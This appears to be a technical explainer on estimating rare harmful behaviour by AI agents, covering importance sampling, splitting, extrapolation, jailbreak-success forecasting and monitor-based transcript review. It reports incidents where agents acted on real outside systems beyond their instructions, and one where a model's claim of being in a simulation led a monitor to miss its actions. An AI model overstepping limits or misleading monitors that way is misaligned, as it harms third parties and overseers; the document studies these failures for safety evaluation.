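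To calculate a weight, the tester passes the transcript through both models and multiplies the probability ratios for all the tokens the agent wrote. Tool results cancel out of the ratio if the environment would respond to the same actions in the same way. The tester needs token probabilities from both models, which outside evaluators often can't get.

In the best case, all harmful runs have the same weight, and the 1,000 runs in the example estimate the rate with a relative standard error of about 9.5%. Ordinary sampling would need about 111 million runs to match that precision.

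*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an early study, tried importance sampling on small language models, but only for a single output token, with the randomness coming from the input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied it to whole replies, and began by showing how much a single sample can miss. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but answered 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries when it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities.

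They made each variant by weakening the internal activity associated with refusal. A variant that differs too much from the original model produces very uneven weights, so they kept each one closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the original model after the opening of the reply. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the best combination.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, so they cannot confirm much lower estimates, such as the five in a trillion that Angell and colleagues give for one request to Phi-4. The models were all small, answered without separate reasoning, and gave only one reply. The paper includes a formula for longer conversations but does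 not test it.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested their method on much rarer events whose true probability they could calculate separately, mostly the appearance of one particular token. They trained the variant to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original model. On GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, the events had probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. The method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Counting training, the saving was still more than 800-fold.

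For events that required three particular words in any order, the largest saving was only 11-fold, and for the most common of these events, training used far more computation than it saved. The texts were also at most 50 tokens long, shorter than many single agent steps.

### Why the weights fail over long runs

A run's weight is a product of ratios, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each step. Suppose the terms are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two models' probabilities for a step typically differ by about 10%. After *T* steps, the log-weight's variance, σ², is 0.01*T*. If the log-weight is roughly normal, *N* weighted runs provide about as much information as *N*/*e*<sup>σ²</sup> unweighted ones.

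| Steps | Variance of the log-weight | Factor by which the sample shrinks | Effective sample from 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 7,400 |
| 500 | 5 | 148 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,000 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 485 million | 0.00004 |

A difference of 10% per step is small. If the agent writes 400 tokens in each step, it corresponds to about 0.5% per token.

The collapse is easy to miss. After 1,000 steps, half of the weighted total comes from the roughly one run in 1,300 with a weight above 148. A test with 500 harmful runs has a 68% chance of containing none of these high-weight runs, and the estimated rate will then usually be less than half the true rate. The effective sample size calculated from the observed weights doesn't reveal the problem, because it also leaves out the weights that never appeared. Yang and colleagues used it to adjust their training but warned that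 it can't guarantee that a variant covers all the ways an event can happen.

The shrinkage in the table describes runs in general, whereas the error of the estimate depends on the harmful ones. If *r* is the share of the variant's runs that contain an event, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

(1/*N*) [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]

Here *D* is the variance of the weights among harmful runs, divided by the square of their mean. With 1,000 runs and *r* = 0.1, the standard error is 9.5% of the true rate when *D* is 0. If the weights among harmful runs were as uneven as the weights among all runs after 1,000 steps, *D* would be about 22,000 and the standard error would be 15 times the true rate.

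One remedy is to use the variant for only part of the run. If it controls 50 steps and the original model controls the rest, the sample shrinks by a factor of only about 1.6. But the tester has to know which 50 steps matter. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the variant would have had to take over when the real company appeared, after about 1,800 ordinary actions.

Another precaution is to take one run in ten from the original model and calculate every weight against the combined set, as *p*/(0.1*p* + 0.9*q*). No weight can then exceed 10, so the test never needs more than about ten times as many runs as ordinary sampling. This limits the damage from a bad variant but doesn't make it useful. Mixing the models token by token, as Angell and colleagues did, doesn't give this protection over a long run, because a limit of 10 on each token's ratio allows a weight of up to 10<sup>100</sup> after 100 tokens.

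### Extrapolating from a less safe model

*Logit path extrapolation* also uses a less safe variant but doesn't need weights. Logits are the scores that a language model converts into token probabilities. The tester blends the two models' logits for each token:

blended logits = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe variant

Setting α = 0 gives the less safe variant, and setting α = 1 gives the original model. The tester measures the event rate at values of α where events are common enough to count, plots the logarithm of the rate against α, and extends a straight line to α = 1. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the estimated rate for the original model is about 1 in 3,200.

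The forecast can be very sensitive to a few events. If the 1% came from one event in 100 runs, a second event would have raised the forecast to about one in 560, nearly six times as high. Measuring the rate at more values of α makes the line less sensitive to any one event.

The published test of logit path extrapolation used Qwen 3 4B, a version of it with refusal removed, and 200 harmful requests. It focused on requests the original model had refused 100 times in a row. Each method had to predict which of these the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. Logit path extrapolation matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it also beat importance sampling. But the score measured only how well each method ranked the requests, so a method could do well while getting every rate wrong by the same factor. The 30-fold saving therefore isn't directly comparable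 with the 10- to 20-fold saving from importance sampling.

The straight line is an empirical pattern that held for response rates below 50%. For any single reply, the mathematics of blending makes the log-probability curve bend downwards as α rises, so a straight line would overestimate the original model's probability of giving that reply. However, the total rate covers many possible replies, and its curve can bend the other way.

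The forecast can be too low when the less safe variant fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the variant often deletes data but hardly ever publishes passwords, while the original deletes data in one run in a million and publishes passwords in ten in a million. The tester would see deletions become rarer as α rises and forecast a total rate of about one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million. Importance sampling has the same weakness in practice, because a test of realistic size would probably not contain any of the heavily weighted password runs needed to correct the estimate.

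Logit path extrapolation has no weights to multiply, so it avoids the collapse shown in the table. Its inventors suggest using it for any test with a pass-or-fail result, including conversations with several turns. The published test covered only single replies, so we don't yet know whether the line stays straight over hundreds of steps.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting leaves the model unchanged. The tester chooses an intermediate event that harmful runs pass through, saves the state of each run that reaches it, and continues from there many times with fresh randomness. Suppose an agent can delete an outside party's data only after it has found a password for that party's system and then logged in. The probability of the deletion is

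P(finds password) × P(logs in, given password) × P(deletes data, given login)

If each of these is one in 100, the deletion happens once in a million runs.

| Stage | Starting point | Runs or continuations | Number that succeed | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a password | Beginning of the task | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Logs in | 100 states saved after finding a password | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
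| Deletes data | 100 states saved after logging in | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |

The test uses 10,000 full runs and 20,000 shorter continuations. In 30,000 ordinary runs, the chance of seeing at least one deletion would be only 3%. If all the continuations were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need about 34 million runs to be as precise.

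Because every step comes from the original model, a longer run doesn't produce more extreme weights. The tester doesn't need token probabilities either, only a way to save a run and restart it. (The same ability is useful for finding out what caused an event.)

However, continuations from the same saved state are not fully independent, because they share everything that happened before it. Suppose one in 100 of the states in which the agent has a password always leads to a login, and the rest never do. The average probability of logging in is still one in 100, but there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 saved states leads to a login. The tester would then record no logins and estimate the rate of deletions as zero.

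Dependence between continuations of the same run can cancel the benefit of splitting. Suppose that a severe event in the example campaign can happen only after a milder violation. The tester saves each of the 15 runs with a milder violation just after it occurs and continues each run 200 times, and none of the 3,000 continuations contains a severe event. If the continuations were independent, the upper bound on severe events would be about 1.5 in a million, 100 times lower than the 1.5 in 10,000 from the original runs. If the tester assumes nothing about how continuations of the same run are related, there are only 15 independent observations, and the bound is 2.7 in 10,000, which is worse than the original. (Both calculations use a 97.5% bound for each of the two stages, so that the combined confidence is at least 95%.) To lower this bound, the tester would need more runs with milder violations,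 because more continuations of the same 15 would add no independent observations.

### Choosing intermediate events in an agent run

Most importantly, almost every route to the harmful event must pass through the intermediate one. If some agents delete data through an unprotected server and never need a password, the estimate leaves them out. Yang and colleagues discuss a similar choice for an agent that gains elevated permissions and then runs a destructive delete command. They suggest guiding the search towards delete commands in general, because the harmful event can't happen without one. The search then also includes attempts that fail for lack of permission, which wastes effort but doesn't make the estimate too low, as leaving out harmful runs would.

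The stages should also be about equally difficult. If half of all runs reach the intermediate event, a one-in-a-million failure still has only a one-in-500,000 chance of happening from there. Runs that reach the same stage should be about equally dangerous, because mixing harmless and very dangerous states causes the same problem as in the 100 passwords example.

An agent's actions make better stages than its thoughts, because a log can show that the agent has connected to a machine outside its instructions, while its written reasoning about attacking that machine may be ambiguous or missing. Mythos 5 passed several possible stages between reaching the internet and publishing its package. Opus 4.7's attack had fewer because it began with so little warning.

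Splitting samples more of the random choices within a scenario, but it can't change what the scenario contains. As that run illustrates, if a scenario includes no real company with a similar name, no number of continuations will produce one. Splitting therefore estimates the failure rate only for the scenarios tested.

Saving an agent's state is harder than saving a language model's context. A complete copy includes files, running programs, subagents, stored notes and the state of every server the agent can reach. If the copy omits a program that was about to finish, the continuations will not match what the original run would have done. The copy must also preserve timers. The research model's target shut down after 24 hours, so a restored copy that reset the timer would delay the shutdown that led to the attack. Splitting is therefore practical mainly in fully simulated environments.

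### Grouping runs by progress

When an event has no natural sequence of stages, *adaptive multilevel splitting* creates stages from a score that rises as a run gets closer to the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure. The tester sets a threshold from the current samples' scores, discards the samples below it, copies the survivors, varies the copies, and repeats until the threshold reaches the event. The estimated probability of the event is the product of the fractions of samples that survived each round. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly uses stages of rising severity for models whose internal workings the tester can't see.

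*Weighted ensemble* sampling keeps some of the runs that look harmless, so it can still detect an event that develops in an unexpected way. Suppose the tester starts 100 runs, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look dangerous at a checkpoint. The tester copies those two until there are 50 and keeps a random 50 of the other 98. Each group keeps its total weight, split evenly among its runs, so each dangerous run now has a weight of 0.0004 and each of the others has 0.0196. If five of the dangerous runs end in an event and none of the others does, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or one in 500.

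Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) proved in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that the method's estimate is right on average however the tester groups the runs, although a poor grouping makes it noisier. They tested this on a small story-writing model, with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries.

| How the partial stories were grouped | Efficiency compared with ordinary sampling |
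|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By the toxicity of the text so far | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activity at first, then by toxicity | 2.16 |

Grouping by toxicity alone was worse than ordinary sampling, because the opening words of a story are a poor predictor of how it will end. The model's internal activity was more informative at that point. A good measure of progress groups runs with a similar chance of eventually reaching the event, even if it doesn't estimate that chance. Counting an agent's suspicious actions so far could fail for the same reason as early toxicity, since Opus 4.7 would have scored zero for most of its run.

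Even the best grouping in the table only halved the number of samples needed. With 14,336 samples per estimate, its standard deviation was 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the true rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The standard deviation would have been about 2.9 in 100,000 with ordinary sampling and was 3.7 in 100,000 with the importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues, so that method did worse than ordinary sampling on this prompt. Its 10- to 20-fold saving evidently depends on the model and the event.

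Weighted ensembles have another advantage when the definition of the event changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the same stories. Estimates from their best groupings stayed within about 3% of the true rate, while estimates from importance sampling with a specialised variant were about 60% too low at the lowest threshold. A variant built to produce one kind of harm may hardly ever produce another kind that the tester later decides to include.

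*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* combines importance sampling with this kind of copying and discarding. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) adapted the method to language models. A learned "twist" function predicts from a partial text how likely the finished text is to have the desired property. The sampler chooses continuations with high twist values more often, uses weights to correct for this bias, and periodically copies promising partial texts and drops the rest.

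The copying addresses the problem of long runs. *Foresight* (2026), which simulates physical systems, found that weights from a variant alone degenerated over long molecular paths. Copying and discarding reset the weights, but made the method subject to any errors in the twist. That is encouraging for long agent runs, but an agent's twist would have to detect early signs of an event for which there may be no training examples. On the story prompt, twisted sampling had a standard deviation of 4.3 in 100,000, so it too did worse than ordinary sampling. Four of the researchers behind the weighted ensemble study had earlier developed an adaptive multilevel version of twisted sampling. They class it with the methods that need a specialised variant, and present the weighted ensemble as a way to avoid that extra training.

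### Reading probabilities and searching for likely failures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including those it doesn't choose, so researchers can measure some events without seeing them. Yang and colleagues calculated their reference values this way. At each point in an ordinary text, they recorded the probability that the target token would come next, stopping if it appeared, and then added up the recorded values. The average of these sums over many texts estimates the probability that the token appears at least once. For the rarest events in their main tests, the standard error was only about 1% of the true value.

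For an agent, a tester could do the same with one exact dangerous command. If the model gave it a probability of one in a billion at each of 2,000 steps, that run would contribute two in a million to the average, even though the command never appeared. But agents usually reason before they act, and the command may have almost no chance until the agent starts reasoning about it. The tester still has to sample that rare reasoning. The sum also leaves out every other command with the same effect.

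A tester can go further and search for harmful outputs directly, then use the model's token probabilities to calculate the exact probability of each one found. Adding up the probabilities of all the different outputs found gives a lower bound on the rate of harmful outputs. This bound has no sampling error, though it relies on the judgement that the outputs are harmful. Jones and colleagues used the simplest version in most of their experiments, calculating the probability of one fixed harmful answer in a single pass through the model.

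A search can also rule out likely failures. An output can never be more probable than its beginning, so the searcher can discard any partial output whose probability is below a chosen limit. If the limit is one in a million, at most a million partial outputs of any given length can remain, so the search is finite and often feasible for short replies. If it finds no harmful output, no single harmful output has a probability above one in a million.

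The total rate could still be above one in a million. Ten thousand slightly different harmful replies, each with a probability of one in 10 million, add up to a rate of one in 1,000. To bound the total from above, the searcher has to confirm that outputs are safe and subtract their combined probability from 1. That quickly becomes impossible as the text gets longer. Yang and colleagues note that GPT-2 Small has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible outputs of only ten tokens. Most of them are very unlikely, but even if a model's most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, its most likely 1,000-token output has a probability of about 10<sup>−46</sup>.

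Testers can also get a lower bound on the original agent's failure rate by limiting how much more likely a variant can make any run. If the variant makes no run more than 1,000 times as likely as the original does, and 1% of the variant's runs contain a failure, the original's failure rate must be at least 1 in 100,000, apart from sampling error in the 1%. The tester has to enforce the limit over the whole run, because a factor of 2 per token could compound to 2<sup>100</sup> after only 100 tokens. A high lower bound can show that an agent is too dangerous to release, but a low one is not evidence that the agent is safe.

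### Forecasting from tested queries to deployed ones

The methods described so far measure how often a model fails on a given query or scenario. In real use, the model will receive many more queries than anyone has tested, and some will be more dangerous than any in the test.

Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous. For each query *i*, they estimate an *elicitation probability* *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that one reply shows the harmful behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ<sub>*i*</sub> = −ln(−ln *p<sub>i</sub>*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

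ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

In extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, many distributions have tails of this shape. The line implies that −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast reduces it by a third again for each further tenfold increase in queries.

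| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 13.8 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude 3-generation models and their base versions. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed badly. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten with the highest risk. Relying on ten values makes the forecast sensitive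 to which queries happened to be in the sample.

The example campaign could not use this method directly. With 50 runs per scenario, the smallest nonzero rate that can be observed is 2%, and no severe events occurred in any scenario. The tester would first need importance sampling, splitting or token probabilities to measure the much smaller rates in individual scenarios.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast a different quantity. Their method, SABER, estimates the share of harmful requests that will succeed at least once if an attacker tries each one *N* times. It assumes that the success rates of the requests follow a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), and estimates *a* and *b* from a small number of attempts on each. The share of requests still unsuccessful then falls in proportion to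 *N*<sup>−*a*</sup>, so a tester who has made *n* attempts can forecast

share unsuccessful after *N* attempts = share unsuccessful after *n* × (*n*/*N*)<sup>*a*</sup>

If 40% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4, about 16% will still not have succeeded after 1,000. A forecast that assumes every request has the same success rate would be almost zero, because it doesn't account for the easiest requests succeeding first and the hardest remaining.

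SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25.) The success rate after one attempt poorly predicted the rate after more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack started with a lower success rate than another but had a higher one by the fifteenth attempt.

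These forecasts cover a tenfold range for attacks that already succeed fairly often. A beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, so the forecast eventually approaches 100%, even if some requests are completely safe. When a test records no events, as with the campaign's severe events, the best-fitting distribution puts every rate at zero, so there is nothing to extrapolate.

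Neither forecast is reliable if the deployed queries differ from the tested ones. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values are specific to one set of requests and may change with another. Even small changes in wording can make a forecast unreliable. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of a harmful reply was one in 5,000 with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording.

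They then used some of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the others, with good results. But they divided the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the second group was closely related to others in the first. This split tests whether the method can predict new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting new kinds of request.

An agent may also meet situations that the test did not include. Suppose one deployed run in 10,000 includes such a situation, and the agent causes a severe event in 10% of those runs. A million runs would then contain about 10 severe events that no curve fitted to the tested scenarios could have predicted.

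## Choosing which transcripts people read

The 15 milder violations in the example campaign are those that a monitor flagged and a person then confirmed. The runs that nobody read may contain others, and the tester needs a way to estimate how many.

### Why most flagged runs are harmless

A monitor's *sensitivity* is the share of events that it catches. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of event-free runs that it flags. Suppose 20 of the campaign's runs contain a milder violation, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

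| | With a violation | Without a violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 200 | 215 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 19,780 | 19,785 |

The monitor classifies 99% of all runs correctly, yet only 7% of the runs it flags contain a violation. False alarms outnumber real cases because there are a thousand times as many clean runs as runs with violations. If only two runs contained a violation, fewer than 1% of the flagged runs would be real cases.

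Cutting false alarms therefore saves readers much more work than catching more violations does. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor would flag about 35 runs, 15 of them real violations, while with perfect sensitivity and the original false-positive rate it would flag 220, 20 of them real. But a stricter monitor usually misses more violations, so the tester can't simply raise the threshold until the workload is manageable.

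A long series of false alarms may also make readers too quick to dismiss the next one. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. It didn't say why, but workload is one plausible reason, because flawed environments were arriving faster than its staff could filter or fix them. A tester can guard against wrong dismissals by having a second person check a random sample of the dismissed warnings.

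### Reviewing in stages

The most careful monitor may cost too much to use on every run. Testers can instead start with a cheap filter, then use slower, more accurate methods on the runs it selects. In the example campaign, this process could produce the same 215 flags.

| Stage | Runs examined | Runs passed on | Violations among those passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 20,000 | 2,000 | 19 |
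| Review by a language model | 2,000 | 215 | 15 |
| Reading by people | 215 | 15 | 15 |

The rules select transcripts containing actions that most violations involve, such as opening a password file, deleting something or connecting to a machine the instructions don't cover. The language model then checks the 2,000 remaining transcripts against the written definition of the event. People review its judgements and record the step at which each violation happened.

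The filter should have a low threshold for passing runs on, because a violation that it discards never reaches the later stages. Passing on another 1,000 clean runs takes some computing time but little human time, as long as the language model rejects most of them.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents sends about 50 runs a week to people for review. At that pace, reading the campaign's 215 flagged runs would take more than four weeks, so the order in which people read them matters.

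The tester can rank the runs by the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. If a severe event is 50 times as bad as a milder violation, a run with a 5% chance of a severe event should come before one with a 90% chance of a milder violation. Among runs of similar severity, the uncertain ones are usually more informative. Reading a run that the monitor puts at 50% will change the tester's view of it either way, whereas a run at 99% will probably turn out as expected.

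If the readers don't have time for the whole list, they should still read a random sample from the bottom of it. Otherwise, the tester has to guess how many of the unread flags were real.

### Sampling the runs that nothing flagged

To find the five violations that the monitor missed, people have to read a random sample of the 19,785 unflagged runs. Even a sample of 1,000 has a 77% chance of containing none of the five.

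A clean sample does limit how many violations the monitor could have missed. If *M* unflagged runs contain a violation, and the readers sample a fraction *f* of the unflagged runs, the chance that they see none of the *M* is about

(1 − *f*)<sup>*M*</sup>

Here *f* is 1,000/19,785, or about 5%. The chance of a clean sample falls below 5% once *M* reaches 58, so the sample is compatible with up to 57 missed violations. The true number of violations could then be as high as 72, and the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 21%. Ruling out ten or more missed violations would take a clean sample of about 5,100 runs.

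This limit holds even if the missed violations all come from a few scenarios, because it describes only the 20,000 existing runs, from which the tester sampled at random. A forecast for future runs still has to allow for clustering. The monitor and the readers found no severe events in the campaign, but by the same arithmetic, a clean sample of 1,000 would not by itself rule out dozens.

Lawyers use the same check, which they call an *elusion test*. In a large lawsuit, software may sort millions of documents into those that could be relevant and those to discard. The lawyers then read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate the *elusion rate*, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

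A low elusion rate can be misleading when the event being sought is rare. The campaign's elusion rate is 5 in 19,785, or 0.025%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would have a rate of only 0.1%. It is better to convert the rate into a number of missed events and compare that with the number found.

Readers should not know which transcripts come from the random sample, since people may skim a transcript they expect to be clean. Mixing flagged and unflagged runs in one queue prevents this.

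### Reading more where violations are likelier

Some unflagged runs are more suspicious than others. *Stratified sampling* divides them into groups and samples each group separately, which lets the tester read a larger share of the suspicious ones. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the division of reading that makes the estimated total most precise. The number of runs to read from group *h* is

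*n<sub>h</sub>* = *n* × *N<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>h</sub>* / ∑ *N<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>h</sub>*

Here *n* is the total number of runs to read, *N<sub>h</sub>* is the number of runs in group *h*, and *σ<sub>h</sub>* is √(*p<sub>h</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>h</sub>*)), where *p<sub>h</sub>* is the tester's guess at the share of the group's runs that contain a violation. The table divides the campaign's unflagged runs into three groups.

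| Group of unflagged runs | Runs | Guessed share with a violation | Runs read, proportional to group size | Runs read, Neyman | Weight with Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor score just below the threshold | 785 | 1 in 250 | 40 | 238 | 3.3 |
| Other runs past step 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 152 | 6.6 |
| All the rest | 18,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 910 | 610 | 29.5 |

If the guesses are right, Neyman allocation reduces the standard error of the estimated number of missed violations from 9.7 to 6.2. Proportional sampling would need about 2,300 runs instead of 1,000 to get the same precision. A standard error of 6.2 is still large when the true number is five.

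The last column shows how many runs each transcript stands for. This number, called an *inverse-probability weight*, is one divided by the probability of selecting that run. Flagged runs have a weight of 1 if people read all of them. Suppose the readers find 15 violations among the flagged runs, one among the runs just below the threshold, and one among the other long runs. The estimated total is 15 + 3.3 + 6.6, or about 25 violations in 20,000 runs. Dividing the 17 violations found by the 1,215 transcripts read would give a rate more than ten times as high, because the readers deliberately chose suspicious transcripts.

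The estimate is also fragile. With these weights, one more violation in the largest group would add 29.5 to the total and more than double it.

If all 1,000 sampled runs were clean, Neyman allocation would also give a higher limit on missed violations, about 86 compared with 57 when every run is sampled at the same rate. This is because any missed violations could be in the largest group, where people read only 3.4% of the runs. Neyman allocation is better for a tester who trusts the guesses and wants the best estimate, but the lower limit from sampling at the same rate doesn't depend on any guesses.

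Anthropic estimated how often its models did something reckless, dishonest or destructive during training and justified it by saying that the website or application was simulated. It sampled training episodes from families of tasks, graded them, and weighted the results by the total number of episodes in the related families. For Mythos 5, the estimate was about 0.025% of training episodes, or one in 4,000.

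The cases were concentrated in tasks where the model operated a graphical interface, some of which had no working solution. In one set of website and computer tasks, the rate was 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training and 0.14% late in it. Reading episodes only from those tasks and applying the result to all of training would have overestimated the overall rate several times over, but a small sample from all of training might have contained no cases. Weighting solves this problem, though it can't correct the graders' mistakes.

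### Estimating missed cases from two monitors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. If most of the second catch is already marked, the first catch must have included most of the fish. Testers can use this method, called *capture–recapture*, with two monitors. If the first finds *n*<sub>1</sub> violations, the second finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* are in both sets, the estimated total is

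*n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*

Suppose the first monitor catches 15 of the campaign's violations and a second catches 12, nine of which the first also caught. The estimated total is 15 × 12/9 = 20. Together the monitors have found 18, so about two violations remain undetected.

People have to confirm the flags before using the formula. If each monitor also flags 200 clean runs, with two in common by chance, the formula applied to the raw counts gives an estimate of 215 × 212/11, or more than 4,100 violations.

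The formula also assumes that the monitors make independent mistakes. If both catch the same easy cases, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. With 11 shared violations instead of nine, the estimate falls to about 16, which is how many the two monitors would have found between them, so almost nothing would appear to be missing. Violations that neither monitor can recognise don't affect the estimate, so the first calculation would still give 20 if the campaign contained another ten of these.

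Two monitors are likely to miss the same harmful actions if both read the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's claims that it was in a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, compared with about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

A monitor that doesn't see the agent's reasoning can miss different violations. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model wrote about the harm it had done, and it flagged none of the actions. A tester who wants to find as many violations as possible should therefore use one monitor that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't. But if the two monitors tend to catch different cases, they will flag fewer of the same violations than independent monitors would, which makes the capture–recapture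 estimate too high. Similar monitors flag more of the same violations, so it is safer to treat their estimate as a rough minimum.

### Reading very long transcripts

Once a run has been chosen for reading, someone still has to find the important parts of it. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes an open-source tool for this, developed mainly at AISI. Its example is a run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write a paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens and involved 79 subagent launches. Subagents produced 89% of the tokens, so a reader who looked only at the main agent's work would have seen about a ninth of the text.

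Transect puts the whole run on one timeline, numbered by the agent's outputs. It extracts some information directly from the log, including context compactions, messages from human operators and the number of tokens used. Language models then divide the run into phases and label them with categories the tester defined in advance. Every label links to the part of the transcript it describes, so a reader can check it. In some settings, another model can review labels with low confidence or low agreement, along with a random sample of the rest.

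Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement between models doesn't make a label correct. Labels for subagents need particular care because they describe the subagent's instructions, which may differ from what it did. If the main agent asked a subagent to tidy up unused files, the label could look harmless even though the subagent deleted another person's data.

For a safety review, the timeline should also mark the first contact with an outside machine, each blocked action and any model output that expresses doubt about whether an action is allowed. A reader can start at the flagged action and work backwards through these points. In the Mythos 5 run, the package was published at about action 1,400, so someone who read only the 50 actions before that would have missed the warning the model wrote to itself at action 82.

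In an unflagged run, readers have no flagged action to start from. Reading only part of each run saves time but greatly weakens the evidence from a clean sample. If people read a random tenth of each of the 1,000 sampled runs, and each violation were visible at only one point, the limit on missed violations would rise from 57 to about 590.

In the example campaign, the hazard of milder violations was highest after step 1,000, so late segments should get more of the reading. The tester could have people read the last 200 steps of every sampled run, the steps after each context compaction, and some random segments from the rest. Each segment then has a known chance of being selected, which the tester can use to weight the violations found in it. The random segments are important because someone who reads only the end of a run may miss an earlier harmful action if the agent quickly moved on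 to something else.

### Searching every transcript by machine

Machines can search far more transcripts than people can. Anthropic began its review of 141,006 cybersecurity runs on 23 July 2026 and found the first three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The fourth incident shows that the list of transcripts can be incomplete, a problem no monitor could have fixed. To work quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search its records, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and one contained the January incident involving the early Opus 4.6. A random sample of the unflagged runs would probably not have revealed the mistake either, since the missing transcripts seem never to have been among the 141,006. To check that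 the list is complete, the tester needs to compare it with a separate record, such as the log of requests to the model.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A filter selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed them. One person reading full-time, at one minute per transcript, would need about 77 years to do the same. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

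This is good evidence that there were few other incidents like the first four, but weaker evidence about other kinds of harm. An agent that destroyed data on a closed network might have left no sign of internet access for the filter to find. Finding the four known incidents again is also an easy test, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Even a search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time.

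A random sample of the discarded transcripts would add little at this scale. If Anthropic checked 100,000 of the 472 million that the filter rejected and found nothing, the filter could still have missed about 14,000 cases.

A search result also depends on the severity threshold. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases on real websites, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the four incidents, so they don't contradict the earlier result.

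The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search this large, and that even Anthropic didn't find an incident from January until August. But Anthropic first found that incident while preparing records for an outside investigator, a kind of check that takes far fewer resources than the large search.

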